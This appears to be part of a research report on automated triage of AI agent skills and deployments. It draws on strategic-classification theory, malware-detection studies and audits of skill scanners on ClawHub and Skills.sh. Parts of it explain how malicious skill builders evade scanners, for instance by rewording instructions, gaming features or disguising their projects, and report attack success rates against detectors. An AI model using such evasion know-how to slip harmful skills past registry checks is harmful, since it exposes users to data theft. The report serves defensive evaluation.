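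Secrecy can also backfire when the registry keeps revising its rule. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), people don't know the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes many times more mistakes than if it had published each rule. Depending on the situation, the multiple grows with how long people remember old rules or with how many different sets of original features can end up looking the same. This happens partly because the decision-maker sees only the features people submit. People who can't pass a published rule leave their features alone, but when the rule is hidden they may change them in vain, and the decision-maker can't tell what they started with.

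The most favourable result concerns partial disclosure. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the decision-maker announce several possible rules and privately choose one. They assume that people are cautious and make a change only if it would satisfy every rule on the list. In a test on artificial data, a rule chosen without accounting for gaming was 62.9% accurate, and the best public rule was 88.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. The extra rules discourage gaming by people who could change enough to satisfy the real rule but not all the others.

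Hiding only the threshold achieves much less. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that it has the same effect as making changes harder, and that it can't raise accuracy above the best possible without gaming. If the registry in the example says its threshold is between 5 and 9, cautious builders aim for 9, and the result is no more accurate than publishing 9. Too much ambiguity also discourages people who deserve to pass.

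The assumption that the builder is cautious matters because it fits a company that a failed review would seriously harm, but not an anonymous builder who loses little from being flagged. The anonymous builder has a strong reason to gamble on satisfying one rule out of three.

### Randomised rules

A registry can also publish its rule in full but leave part of the verdict to chance. In an example from Braverman and Garg, half the population has a feature value of 1 and does not qualify, and the other half has a value of 2 and does. Acceptance is worth 1, and changing a 1 into a 2 costs 0.5. No fixed rule is more than 50% accurate, because if it accepts the 2s, everyone with a 1 will change it to a 2. Suppose the rule instead accepts every 2 and a random half of the 1s. Faking a 2 then raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.5, which equals the cost, so nobody does it and accuracy rises to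 75%. In triage terms, this rule flags half the harmful deployments and none of the harmless ones. Any fixed rule would flag the same share of both.

Randomisation also helps in the case in the bottom row of the table, where faking a point costs 0.1 and the scale stops at 10. If the chance of passing rises steadily from 50% at a score of 0 to 100% at 10, each faked point adds 5 percentage points. That increase is worth 0.1 to the builder, which only matches the cost, so the builder gains nothing by faking. A skill with a true score of 2 passes 60% of the time, and one with a true score of 8 passes 90% of the time. This filter is weak, but a fixed threshold would not filter at all. If the cost falls to 0.01, however, the chance of passing can rise by only 5 percentage points over the whole scale before faking becomes worthwhile. Randomisation therefore keeps a feature useful at lower faking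 costs than a fixed threshold does, but the feature still becomes useless if the cost falls far enough.

The registry also has to stick to the lottery. Once nobody is faking, the scores are all true, so the registry would be more accurate if it dropped the lottery and passed everything above 5. Builders who expect this will go back to faking. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their setting, the decision-maker has a reason to break a randomised rule whenever it beats the best fixed one. They note that the law may also require identical applicants to get identical outcomes. They also show that a fixed rule, which may be easier to commit to than a lottery, can sometimes do better when the features themselves are noisier.

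In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study a decision-maker who updates its rule as cases arrive, and their results are less encouraging about the long run. Randomised methods can make fewer mistakes over a short series of cases, but over a long enough one they can't beat the minimum already known for methods without randomness. The researchers also prefer to draw a rule at random and reveal it before people respond. Earlier work had shown that if the draw stays hidden, the excess mistakes may keep growing in proportion to the number of cases.

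This seems to contradict Braverman and Garg, whose lottery works only because builders don't know how the draw will turn out, but the two papers measure different things. Braverman and Garg compare the lottery with the best fixed rule in a single round, with a known population and known costs. Hutton and colleagues let an adversary choose the cases one after another. A registry with a stable group of mostly honest builders is closer to Braverman and Garg's setting, while one under sustained attack is closer to Hutton's. In either case, a resubmitted skill should keep its original draw so that builders can't beat the published odds by trying again.

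### Builders who intend harm

A builder who plans to steal data may value the low-risk tier far more than an honest builder does. Most examples in this literature are loan applicants and students, who all want roughly the same thing, and it's reasonable to assume they value it about equally.

If everyone's gain were larger by the same factor, the registry would replace the 2 in its calculations with the new figure and raise the threshold, and little else would change. The filter can fail if only the harmful builders gain more. Suppose that faking costs everyone 0.5 a point and that the scale has no upper limit, but that no harmless skill has a true score above 10. Honest builders still gain 2 by passing and will fake just under 4 points, so none of them can reach 14. If a thief with a true score of 5 gains 4.5, little more than twice the honest gain, the registry needs a threshold of 14 to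 keep the thief out, and it will then flag every harmless skill.

Costs may also differ between builders, which can help the registry. Each builder's gain divided by the cost per point determines how many points that builder will fake. The threshold can separate the two groups perfectly as long as this ratio is no higher for harmful builders than for honest ones. A skill that sends stolen data to an outside server needs network access, so a thief who gives that up loses the whole gain, while the honest builder of a text formatter loses nothing. The links in the Apontador spam are the same kind of feature. The positive theorem of Hardt and colleagues no longer holds as stated when costs and gains differ, because it assumes one cost function and one gain for everybody. The hardness results still hold, since the original game is a special case of the more general one. Features that are very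 easy to fake are still useless, especially against a builder who has more to gain.

The registry is also unlikely to know how hard it is for a malicious builder to change the features of its deployment. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, study a learner who must find the right rule among a number of candidates without knowing how each person can change their features. Without gaming, the number of mistakes need only grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a learner might make about ten mistakes with a thousand candidates. When people can change their features in unknown ways of a general kind, the number of mistakes can grow in direct proportion to the number of candidates, which is no better than trying the rules one by one and discarding each when it fails. This is true even if the learner sees everyone's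 features before and after the change, whereas a registry normally sees only what the builder submits.

These are worst-case bounds, and the paper gives much better ones for cases where each person can move only a limited distance and the learner sees the original features in advance. In triage, an exact threshold such as 9 shouldn't be trusted, because it depends on how hard it is for builders to change their features, which nobody has measured. A rough ranking of features is more robust. A registry can tell without measurements that a data thief would find it harder to give up network access than to write a new product description.

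Finally, a malicious builder may have no honest way to qualify. A student can study for the test, and the maker of a hiring tool can remove the ranking function, but a skill whose whole purpose is theft can't become safe and still do what its builder wants. This doesn't change the accuracy results, because the basic model already assumes that nobody improves. It does weaken the argument that a strict threshold pushes builders to make safer products. Only honest builders respond that way, and they also bear the entire social burden. The rule works against malicious builders only if looking harmless takes more effort than the harm is worth to them. Evidence of how often static features make it that hard has to come from the record of malware detectors rather than from theory.

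## What malware detection shows about static features

Malware is software that harms the people whose devices it runs on, for example by stealing their data or encrypting their files for ransom. Antivirus companies have sorted files automatically for decades, largely by static features, while malware authors have tried to make their files look harmless. Malware detection is the closest precedent for triaging AI deployments, because no other kind of triage has been used for so long against builders who try to evade it or has produced so many labelled examples.

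Triaging malware is also similar work to triaging AI deployments. In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) propose a framework in which a classifier scores Windows programs without running them, and investigators start with the highest scores. They state that they do not evaluate it against an adversary who adapts to it. Most published detection rates have the same gap, because they come from malware whose writers wanted to evade antivirus products in general but had never seen the classifier under test.

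### Why no detector can be perfect

Fred Cohen, a pioneer of research on computer viruses, proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. By a virus he meant a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof, in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments*, is by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a perfect detector, D. Given any program, it always finishes and always answers correctly.
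2. Then somebody could write a program, P, that begins by running D on P's own code.
3. If D answers "virus", P stops. If D answers "not a virus", P infects another program.
4. In the first case P infects nothing, so D was wrong to call it a virus. In the second case P is a virus, so D was wrong again.
5. D therefore makes a mistake about P, which contradicts the assumption that it is perfect.

Alan Turing had used the same kind of argument in 1936 to show that no program can always determine whether another program will ever stop. The argument also applies to many other questions about a program's behaviour, such as whether a script will ever send data to an outside server.

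However, Cohen's proof shows only that every detector gets at least one program wrong, and its example is a contrived program that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts. The proof doesn't establish how often a detector will be wrong about programs people actually write. A detector can also avoid missing any virus by flagging every program it can't prove harmless, although it will then raise false alarms. Triage only needs to flag a larger share of harmful deployments than of harmless ones, at a workload reviewers can manage. Cohen's proof doesn't rule that out, but how close real detectors come has to be measured.

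### What a freshly trained detector catches

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest public tests, a data set of 3,238,315 files in six formats: 32-bit and 64-bit Windows programs, Microsoft .NET programs, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. People first submitted the files between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products.

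The labels come from those products. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days after a file's first submission before collecting the verdicts they used, which gave the products time to catch up. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did in a scan at least 30 days after submission. They discarded the files in between.

The data set has 50,500 files, half of them malicious, for each of 64 weeks, plus a special set of hard cases. The first 52 weeks (2,626,000 files) are for training and the last 12 (606,000 files) are for testing, so a classifier is tested only on files that appeared after its training period, like those it would face in use.

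These dates come from VirusTotal. A Windows program also contains a compile date, but this is effectively a declared feature, since nothing forces it to be accurate. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared the two dates across 2.9 million of the files and found that unreliable compile dates were about as common in benign programs as in malicious ones. Some build tools, for example, replace the date with a fixed marker so that building the same program twice produces identical files. A triage rule that treated every wrong date as a lie would flag many honest builders.

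Joyce and colleagues trained a standard classifier that combines hundreds of small decision trees on static features such as a file's size, its digital signature and the text patterns it contains. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the benign test files, the classifier caught 94.48% of the malicious ones. In a test set with 303,000 files of each kind, that means catching about 286,000 malicious files, missing 17,000 and raising 3,000 false alarms.

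This is strong evidence that static features can separate harmful from harmless files, even though many malware writers were trying to prevent it. But the conditions were favourable, because the classifier was at most 12 weeks out of date and much of the malware was probably similar to what it had been trained on. Malware comes in *families* of related programs, and 12 of the 6,787 families in the data account for 34% of the malicious files. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each week but not between weeks, so some test files may closely resemble training files.

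### The files that every antivirus product missed

The hard cases are 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but at least five unrelated products flagged later. Joyce and colleagues call them the *challenge set* and kept them out of the training and test sets. CrowdStrike, a security company that employs one of the authors, explains the reason for this set in *EMBER2024* (2025). The original EMBER data set had become too easy, and a near-perfect benchmark score left researchers little room to show an improvement.

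Joyce and colleagues report no detection rate at 1% false positives for the challenge set, so the 94.48% can't be compared directly with a figure for that set. They report two measures that summarise performance over all thresholds. *ROC AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. *PR AUC* is roughly the average precision as the threshold is lowered to catch more of the malware. The table gives both for a classifier trained on all six formats. The malicious shares are calculated from the file counts.

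| Malicious files in the test | Malicious share of the test | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test set | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| 75 families absent from training | 0.9% | not reported | 0.8992 |
| Challenge set | 2.0% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

By the first measure, the chance that the classifier ranks a malicious file below a benign one rises about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%. The PR AUCs of 0.9971 and 0.5722 can't be compared directly, because precision falls when malware is rarer. The middle row is a fairer comparison because it uses the same benign files as the challenge set. Its malicious files are even rarer, yet the classifier does far better on them. The challenge files must therefore be difficult for some reason other than belonging to new families. Recency alone can't explain the difficulty either, since many of them date from the training period.

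Success on ordinary files is also a poor guide to success on evasive ones. On ordinary Android apps, a classifier trained only on Android apps beat one trained on all formats, with a PR AUC of 0.9877 against 0.9737. On the Android part of the challenge set, which contains files that other detectors had all missed, the Android-only classifier scored 0.2374 and the all-format classifier scored 0.7644. A registry that chose between them by their results on ordinary apps would have picked the one that did much worse by this measure on the challenge set.

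Joyce and colleagues gathered as many undetected files as they could find, 6,315 in all, but filled the rest of the data set by quota, so the ratio between the two is a poor estimate of how often evasion succeeds. Some of the undetected files may also have been missed simply because they were new.

A more serious problem is that the challenge set contains only files that antivirus products eventually caught. A malicious file that none of them ever flags enters the data as benign, and the classifier learns to pass similar files. *AndroTruth* (2025), a data set of Android malware identified from experts' technical reports, includes samples from the Gigabud family that no antivirus engine flagged in the available scans. Detection rates based on antivirus labels therefore leave out the most successful evaders.

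### How tests flatter detectors

Older studies often reported better results than those for EMBER2024, with scores of up to 0.99 on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) argue that two flaws in test design inflate such scores.

*Temporal bias* arises when a test ignores the order in which files appeared. In ten-fold cross-validation, a common method, researchers divide the data at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. A classifier may then train on a malware family's 2018 members and be tested on its 2015 members, which would be impossible in real use. A related mistake is to collect the malware and the harmless apps from different years. The classifier can then score well by recognising the year, for instance from the Android features an app uses.

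*Spatial bias* arises when the test contains an unrealistic share of malware. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, it flags 80 malicious and 45 harmless ones, so its precision is 64%. If 900 are malicious, it flags 720 malicious apps and only five harmless ones, and its precision is 99%. The detector hasn't improved at all. (Stefan Axelsson made the same point about base rates in intrusion detection.)

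To measure the effect of these biases, Kan and colleagues collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. About 10% were malware, roughly the average of several estimates of malware's share of real apps. They trained two classifiers on the apps from 2014 and tested them, without updates, on each month's apps from 2015 to 2018. Drebin adds up weighted features such as permissions and calls to the operating system, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features.

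They summarise the results with a measure called *area under time*, or AUT. For a performance measure P over N months, it is

AUT(P, N) = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ [P(k) + P(k + 1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

The AUT is the average height of the line that joins the monthly results. If F1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months, the two segments have average heights of 0.7 and 0.5, so the AUT is 0.6. A classifier that was perfect every month would score 1.

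With cross-validation and 90% malware in both training and testing, Drebin and DeepDrebin both had an F1 of 0.98. With a realistic 10% malware, F1 fell to 0.85 for Drebin and 0.84 for DeepDrebin. When the apps were also in chronological order, the area under time (AUT) for F1 over the 48 months was only 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin. Kan and colleagues estimated the total loss at up to 50%. The table shows how AUT for F1 fell from year to year.

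| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Over the four years, Drebin's precision averaged 0.75 but its sensitivity only 0.39. Most of the apps it flagged were still malware, but it missed about 60% of the malware. The growth in missed malware matters for triage because reviewers who saw only the flagged apps could easily have concluded that the classifier was working well.

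These figures show what happens when a detector is left unchanged for four years, which nobody would do in normal use. The apps are also old, but the problem persists. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested Android detectors over increasing gaps between training and testing, and found that even the agreement between different types of features declined with time. Combining several types of evidence may therefore not protect a registry from drift. On Windows, *EXE-Bench* (2026) ranks detectors on accuracy, robustness and performance over time. MalConv, a well-known neural network, ranks high on accuracy alone but drops when the other two criteria are included.

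The speed of the decline depends on the type of file. Kan and colleagues found much less drift in Windows programs and PDFs than in Android apps, and they suggest this is because Windows and the PDF format change more slowly. A Windows detector trained on three months of data had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. The PDF data covered only 14 weeks in 2012, which is too short a period to show much. AI agents and the skills written for them change quickly, so if that explanation is right, Android is the better comparison.

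### What retraining recovers

A detector can recover much of this loss by training on new files as experts label them. When Kan and colleagues retrained their two Android classifiers every month on all the new apps, AUT rose from 0.50 to 0.79 for one and from 0.49 to 0.82 for the other. That took 201,490 labels. They cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling these four years' worth of apps would take almost seven years.

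Labelling far fewer files can give most of the benefit if they are the right files. In *active learning*, the classifier picks the new files it is least sure about, and experts label only those. With 1% of the apps labelled each month, or 1,993 in total, AUT was 0.63 for Drebin and 0.65 for DeepDrebin, recovering almost half of what full labelling did. With 10% labelled, AUT was 0.71 and 0.75.

A registry could instead have its reviewers examine the uncertain cases without retraining its model on the results. In another of Kan and colleagues' experiments, Drebin set aside 29,391 uncertain apps for review over the four years, and its AUT on the rest was only 0.54. It did much better when it was retrained on about 20,000 apps that experts had labelled.

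In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results for 1.5 million Windows programs from the two earlier EMBER data sets. They trained a detector on one month of data and tested it on each later month, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%.

| Updates after the first month | Average sensitivity |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.6% |
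| Experts label every new file | 86.7% |
| Experts label 10%, chosen at random | 79.0% |
| Experts label 10%, chosen by the best method | 85.5% |
| The detector labels the 10% it is surest about | 50.8–52.1% |

The untouched detector did much worse here than Kan and colleagues' Windows results might suggest, even though the data overlap heavily. The two tests used different types of classifier, lengths of training and definitions of malware. Part of the drop in both tests may also be artificial, because the 2018 data set was deliberately built with harder malware than the 2017 one. The 30-percentage-point gap is therefore an uncertain measure of natural drift. The comparison between update methods is more reliable, because they were all tested on the same files.

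The bottom row shows a risk of automating the whole process. A detector retrained on its own confident labels did worse than one that wasn't retrained, and it generally got worse still as it labelled more files. The malware it had missed was added to its training data as harmless software. A skill registry would make a similar mistake if it retrained its classifier on the assumption that every skill it had passed was safe.

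Minnei and colleagues also looked at why detectors get worse over time. Each month they counted the features that still pointed to the same class as in the training data, and subtracted those that had stopped doing so or switched to the other class. When this score fell, F1 tended to fall too, with a correlation of 0.72 for Windows programs and 0.58 for Android apps. A registry could keep a similar count for its own features, but it would need recent, reliable labels.

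None of these studies separates malware authors' responses to detection from ordinary changes in software. *Trident* (2026) describes drift in malware as a cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders, but Android apps would have changed between 2014 and 2018 even if every author had been honest. Retraining helps with both kinds of change, so its success doesn't show that a detector can cope with a builder who is responding to the detector's latest version.

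### What robust training leaves exposed

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, began with a detector designed to adapt to drift using only 500 labelled files a month. They tested it on Windows malware from August to December 2024, when 35% to 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before.

Li and colleagues considered two attackers, one with full access to the detector's internal workings and one who sees only the scores it gives. Without special protection, the first got past the detector 100% of the time and the second 13% of the time. The researchers then tried *robust training*, in which the detector also learns from examples produced by the attack it is meant to resist. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded afterwards, and the share of unaltered malware that the detector still caught.

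| Trained to resist | Full access, weaker attack | Full access, stronger attack | Scores only | Unaltered malware caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Full access, weaker attack | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Full access, stronger attack | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Scores only, recent malware | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Scores only, recent and older malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

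Robust training works well against the attack it was designed for. But training against one attacker gave no protection, or no reliable protection, against the other, and training against the weaker full-access attack did little to stop the stronger one. To rely on it, a registry would have to guess correctly what its adversaries know and how strong their attacks will be.

The last column is just as important. The detector in the bottom row was the hardest for the scores-only attacker to get past, but it missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware. Multiplying the share of unaltered malware a detector catches by the share of attacks that fail gives a rough estimate of how much malware it would catch against this attacker: about 66% for the detector trained on recent malware, 61% for the unprotected one, and 30% for the one in the bottom row. These figures are probably a little optimistic,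 because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine detectors in their study had caught. Even for the unprotected detector, failing to catch unaltered malware was a bigger problem than this attack.

The 100% figure comes from the full-access test, which altered the detector's numerical input and did not produce working malware, so it shows what is possible in principle and not what malware authors achieve. The 13% figure comes from working programs but is specific to this detector. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against another type of detector.

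### How far the comparison carries over to AI deployments

The main reason to expect similar results for AI deployments is that the incentives are the same. A thief who publishes an agent skill, like a malware author, wants to reach users without attracting attention. Some skills also contain scripts, which are ordinary programs, so evidence about programs applies to them directly.

The wording of a skill is also easier to change than the features of malware. Malware authors have to keep their programs working, which limits what they can alter, yet some malware still gets past every detection product at first. The builder of a skill can reword a description or an instruction in minutes. In the theory of strategic classification, a feature is less useful when it is easier to change, so a triage tool that relies on wording should be easier to evade than a malware detector.

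There is already some evidence that tests can overstate how well skill classifiers work, as they did for malware detectors. Hou and Yang's classifier, for example, did much worse on new skills when their authors were also new to it. Recognising authors it already knew probably raised its score on the easier test, much as recognising malware families raises a detector's score in cross-validation.

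The comparison is weaker in other respects. A processor executes a program's instructions in a fixed way, but an AI model has to interpret the instructions in a skill. Two skills with no words in common may have the same effect, and one skill may have different effects on different models. Counts of words and code patterns are therefore less suited to describing a skill than a Windows program.

A language model, however, can read a skill's instructions and judge whether they fit its stated purpose, which is much harder to do with a compiled program. Malware research offers little evidence of how well this works. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified Windows programs with 80.1% accuracy, against 98.5% for a conventional classifier. Gemini's accuracy on samples from 2025 was only 64.2%.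 This result does not show that language models are poor at reviewing skills, because Gemini had to work from code reconstructed from compiled programs, which is very different from the ordinary prose of a skill, and Google has since released much stronger models.

Labels are also much scarcer for skills than for malware. EMBER2024 has more than 1.6 million malicious files, while Hou and Yang's test set has 55 malicious skills. In a set that small, a 1% false-positive rate means flagging about three harmless skills, and a scanner that caught all 55 malicious skills could still miss 5% of malicious skills in general. Drift would be hard to measure, because 55 cases spread over a year come to about one a week. Skills also have no equivalent of the roughly 70 established antivirus products whose verdicts, months later, supplied the labels for EMBER2024.

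The harm an AI deployment does often depends on its context. Ransomware is harmful on almost any computer, whereas a skill that reads a mailbox may be useful to one person but cause a serious leak at a company that handles medical records. Malware researchers also encounter borderline cases but tend to leave them out. Kan and colleagues excluded the roughly 9% of apps in their source collection that only a few antivirus products flagged, and Joyce and colleagues discarded files with uncertain labels. The published detection rates therefore apply to clear cases. Unclear cases probably make up a larger share of AI deployments, and they most need a reviewer.

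The malware figures are a reasonable guide to how well triage will work on the scripts in malicious skills, but are probably too optimistic for word-based checks of the skills' instructions. They are almost no use for predicting how triage will do on a system like the hiring tool, which contains no malicious code and whose risk tier depends on how recruiters use it. The testing methods apply more broadly than the figures do. A registry can test its classifier on skills that are newer than its training data and come from unfamiliar authors, fix the false-positive rate in advance, and have people label a few of the submissions that passed as well as those it flagged.

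## How scanners perform on AI agent skills

Agent skills provide the most direct public test of automated triage on AI deployments. Registries scan them mostly without running them. On ClawHub, anyone can read both the files and the verdicts, but outsiders rarely see the files or risk ratings of hiring tools and companies' internal agents. Some skill builders also intend harm. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) recounts an audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills that found 341 malicious ones, a count that rose to 824 as the registry grew.

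Not every registry scans its skills. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, list two that run no scanner at all, including SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files. ClawHub runs several. In the data that Koc and colleagues collected on 31 May 2026, each skill had results from up to three:

- *Static analysis* searches the text and code for patterns such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords.
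- *VirusTotal* runs its antivirus products on the skill's files.
- *SkillSpector*, made by the chip company NVIDIA, uses rules and a language model to look for risks in the instructions, such as more authority than the task needs.

Another language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then reads these results along with the skill's origin and moderation record, and gives a final verdict. It rated 61.9% of 67,453 skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. "Suspicious" means a user should review the skill before trusting it, and the category includes many legitimate skills that are poorly explained. Koc and colleagues work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, so they are describing their own organisations' tools. They warn against treating the verdicts as ground truth, since the labels they released are all automated.

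### How little the scanners agree

Three studies compared scanners on the same skills. Xiong and Zhang compared static analysis, VirusTotal and a language-model scanner. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied Skills.sh, a registry that points to skills stored on GitHub. They compared three commercial scanners that the registry uses with Cisco's Skill Scanner and their own GPT-5.3 check.

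| Study | Skills | Scanners | At least one flagged | All flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 | 3 | 24,148 (39.0%) | 446 |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 3 | 35,600 (52.8%) | 468 |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 27,111 | 5 | 8,402 (31.0%) | 33 |

In Xiong and Zhang's study, all three scanners flagged the same 446 skills, and one or two of them flagged another 23,702. The language-model scanner was the only one to flag 15,874 of those. It rated 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious. In the data from Koc and colleagues, 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner. No pair of scanners scored above 0.082 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

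Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners detect different kinds of risk. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final verdict called malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Among skills judged suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. The antivirus products behind VirusTotal detect harmful code, whereas SkillSpector mostly flags excessive authority and poor disclosure. A registry that dropped one scanner for disagreeing with the other would miss a whole kind of risk. However, the model that gives the final verdict receives the scanners' results as input, so these percentages can't show which scanner is right.

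A warning can also be accurate without being a reason to reject a skill. For example, one skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer through an existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the final verdict was clean because the skill is open about what it does. SkillSpector flagged 32.7% of all skills with a clean verdict.

The share of skills that a scanner flags can change quickly. Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal marked 36.2% of skills on ClawHub as failing in early 2026. The figure was about 8% in the May and June data from the other two studies. None of the papers explains the drop, which may reflect changes in the registry, the scanner or how the results were recorded.

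### What human reviewers found

Only independent labels can show which scanner is right. Xiong and Zhang obtained such labels for skills on ClawHub, which had grown so fast that it depended on automated checks. To be able to reproduce each skill's exact files, they kept only skills whose current version matched a complete copy in an archive from March. This left 276 skills, and at least one scanner had flagged 122 of them.

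They sampled 180 of the 276 skills, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged. Two reviewers with seven and five years' experience labelled each skill independently, without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 skills deserved a flag and 111 did not. The table shows how the scanners compared, with the sample weighted to represent all 276 skills.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
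| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

All three scanners did better than chance, since each flagged a larger share of the skills that deserved it than of the others. VirusTotal's margin was small, at 25.1% against 15.5%.

A registry that reviewed every skill flagged by at least one of the three scanners would still have missed about a third of the skills that needed review. The reviewers judged that 24.16% of the skills no scanner flagged should have been flagged. Based on the published rates, about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag, and no scanner flagged about 37 of those.

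Reviewers could flag a skill for concerns about privacy, data integrity or money, so an honest but careless skill could be flagged as well as a malicious one. These figures therefore do not mean that a quarter of apparently clean skills are malware. The broad standard also partly explains VirusTotal's low sensitivity.

A sensitive capability alone was not enough for a flag. This was sensible because 85.06% of the readable skills on ClawHub contain text suggesting at least one privileged capability. Text about running shell commands appears in 58.08% of them, and text about network access in 57.06%. Flagging either would send most of the catalogue to reviewers.

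The audit is the best available evidence on ClawHub's scanners, but it is small, so the language-model scanner's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 70%. The 276 skills also had not changed since March, so they may differ from newer or frequently updated ones.

Holzbauer and colleagues concluded that most flags on skills were false alarms. They took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 check had rated high-risk, and used a language model to compare each with the rest of its GitHub project. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious. Two researchers also inspected 18 projects from the flagged set by hand and judged them all benign.

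That 0.52% probably underestimates the share of flagged skills that were harmful. It counts only cases where the project itself looked suspicious, so it misses malicious skills in innocent-looking projects. Even if 15% of the flagged projects were malicious, a sample of 18 would contain no malicious projects about one time in 20. The builder usually writes the surrounding project too, and Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could make it look benign.

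Simple metadata does not solve these problems. The seven features that Xiong and Zhang tested did not reliably predict even whether a skill would stay listed. Across all the June listings, each feature was at least slightly more common or higher among skills still listed in July, but among the listings created by 20 March, all seven associations were reversed.

Only 1,601 of the 65,175 skills listed in June were gone by July. The result doesn't show how well such features would detect malicious skills, because builders may withdraw good skills and malicious ones can stay up until somebody notices them.

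### One scanner, two very different scores

Controlled benchmarks avoid some of these difficulties because their skills are already labelled malicious or benign. But their results depend heavily on where the skills come from, as they did for a scanner called SkillFortify.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) introduced the scanner SkillFortify and tested it on 540 computer-generated examples, half of them malicious. The examples covered 13 types of attack and three formats: skills for Anthropic's Claude Code, skills for OpenClaw, and configuration files for the Model Context Protocol. SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious examples and flagged none of the benign ones. Twelve of the 20 it missed relied on a name that resembled or clashed with another package's, which a scanner can't recognise without a list of legitimate names.

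SkillFortify also comes with a mathematical guarantee. For the kinds of behaviour its model covers, a skill it reports as free of violations can't use resources the skill doesn't declare. Bhardwaj distinguishes this from a guarantee of detecting malware. A skill can stay within its declaration and still be harmful, because the builder decides what to declare.

In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) then tested SkillFortify on a much broader collection of skills, alongside SkillSpector, Cisco's scanner and a simple classifier that they trained on the words in the skills. They combined public data sets, removed duplicates and discarded skills with conflicting labels, which left 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 benign ones.

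They first divided the skills at random, so the classifier was trained and tested on skills from the same sources. Then they held back three whole sources for testing. The table shows the share of malicious skills each detector caught and the share of benign ones it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Caught, random split | Wrongly flagged, random split | Caught, held-out sources | Wrongly flagged, held-out sources |
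| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word classifier | 96.5% | 9.4% | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| Cisco | 6.5% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 55.3% | 42.1% | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% |

On the held-out sources, SkillFortify flagged a larger share of the benign skills than of the malicious ones, so a reviewer would have found more malicious skills by reading the ones it passed than the ones it flagged.

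One of the three held-out sources was Bhardwaj's own benchmark, which supplied 90 malicious and 90 benign skills for Claude Code. Wang and colleagues also report SkillFortify's results without those skills, so its results on them can be calculated by subtraction. It caught 87 of the 90 malicious skills and flagged none of the benign ones, exactly as Bhardwaj had reported for that format. On the other two sources, it caught 16.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 59.8% of the benign ones. SkillFortify therefore works as described on its own benchmark, and the gap comes from the choice of test skills.

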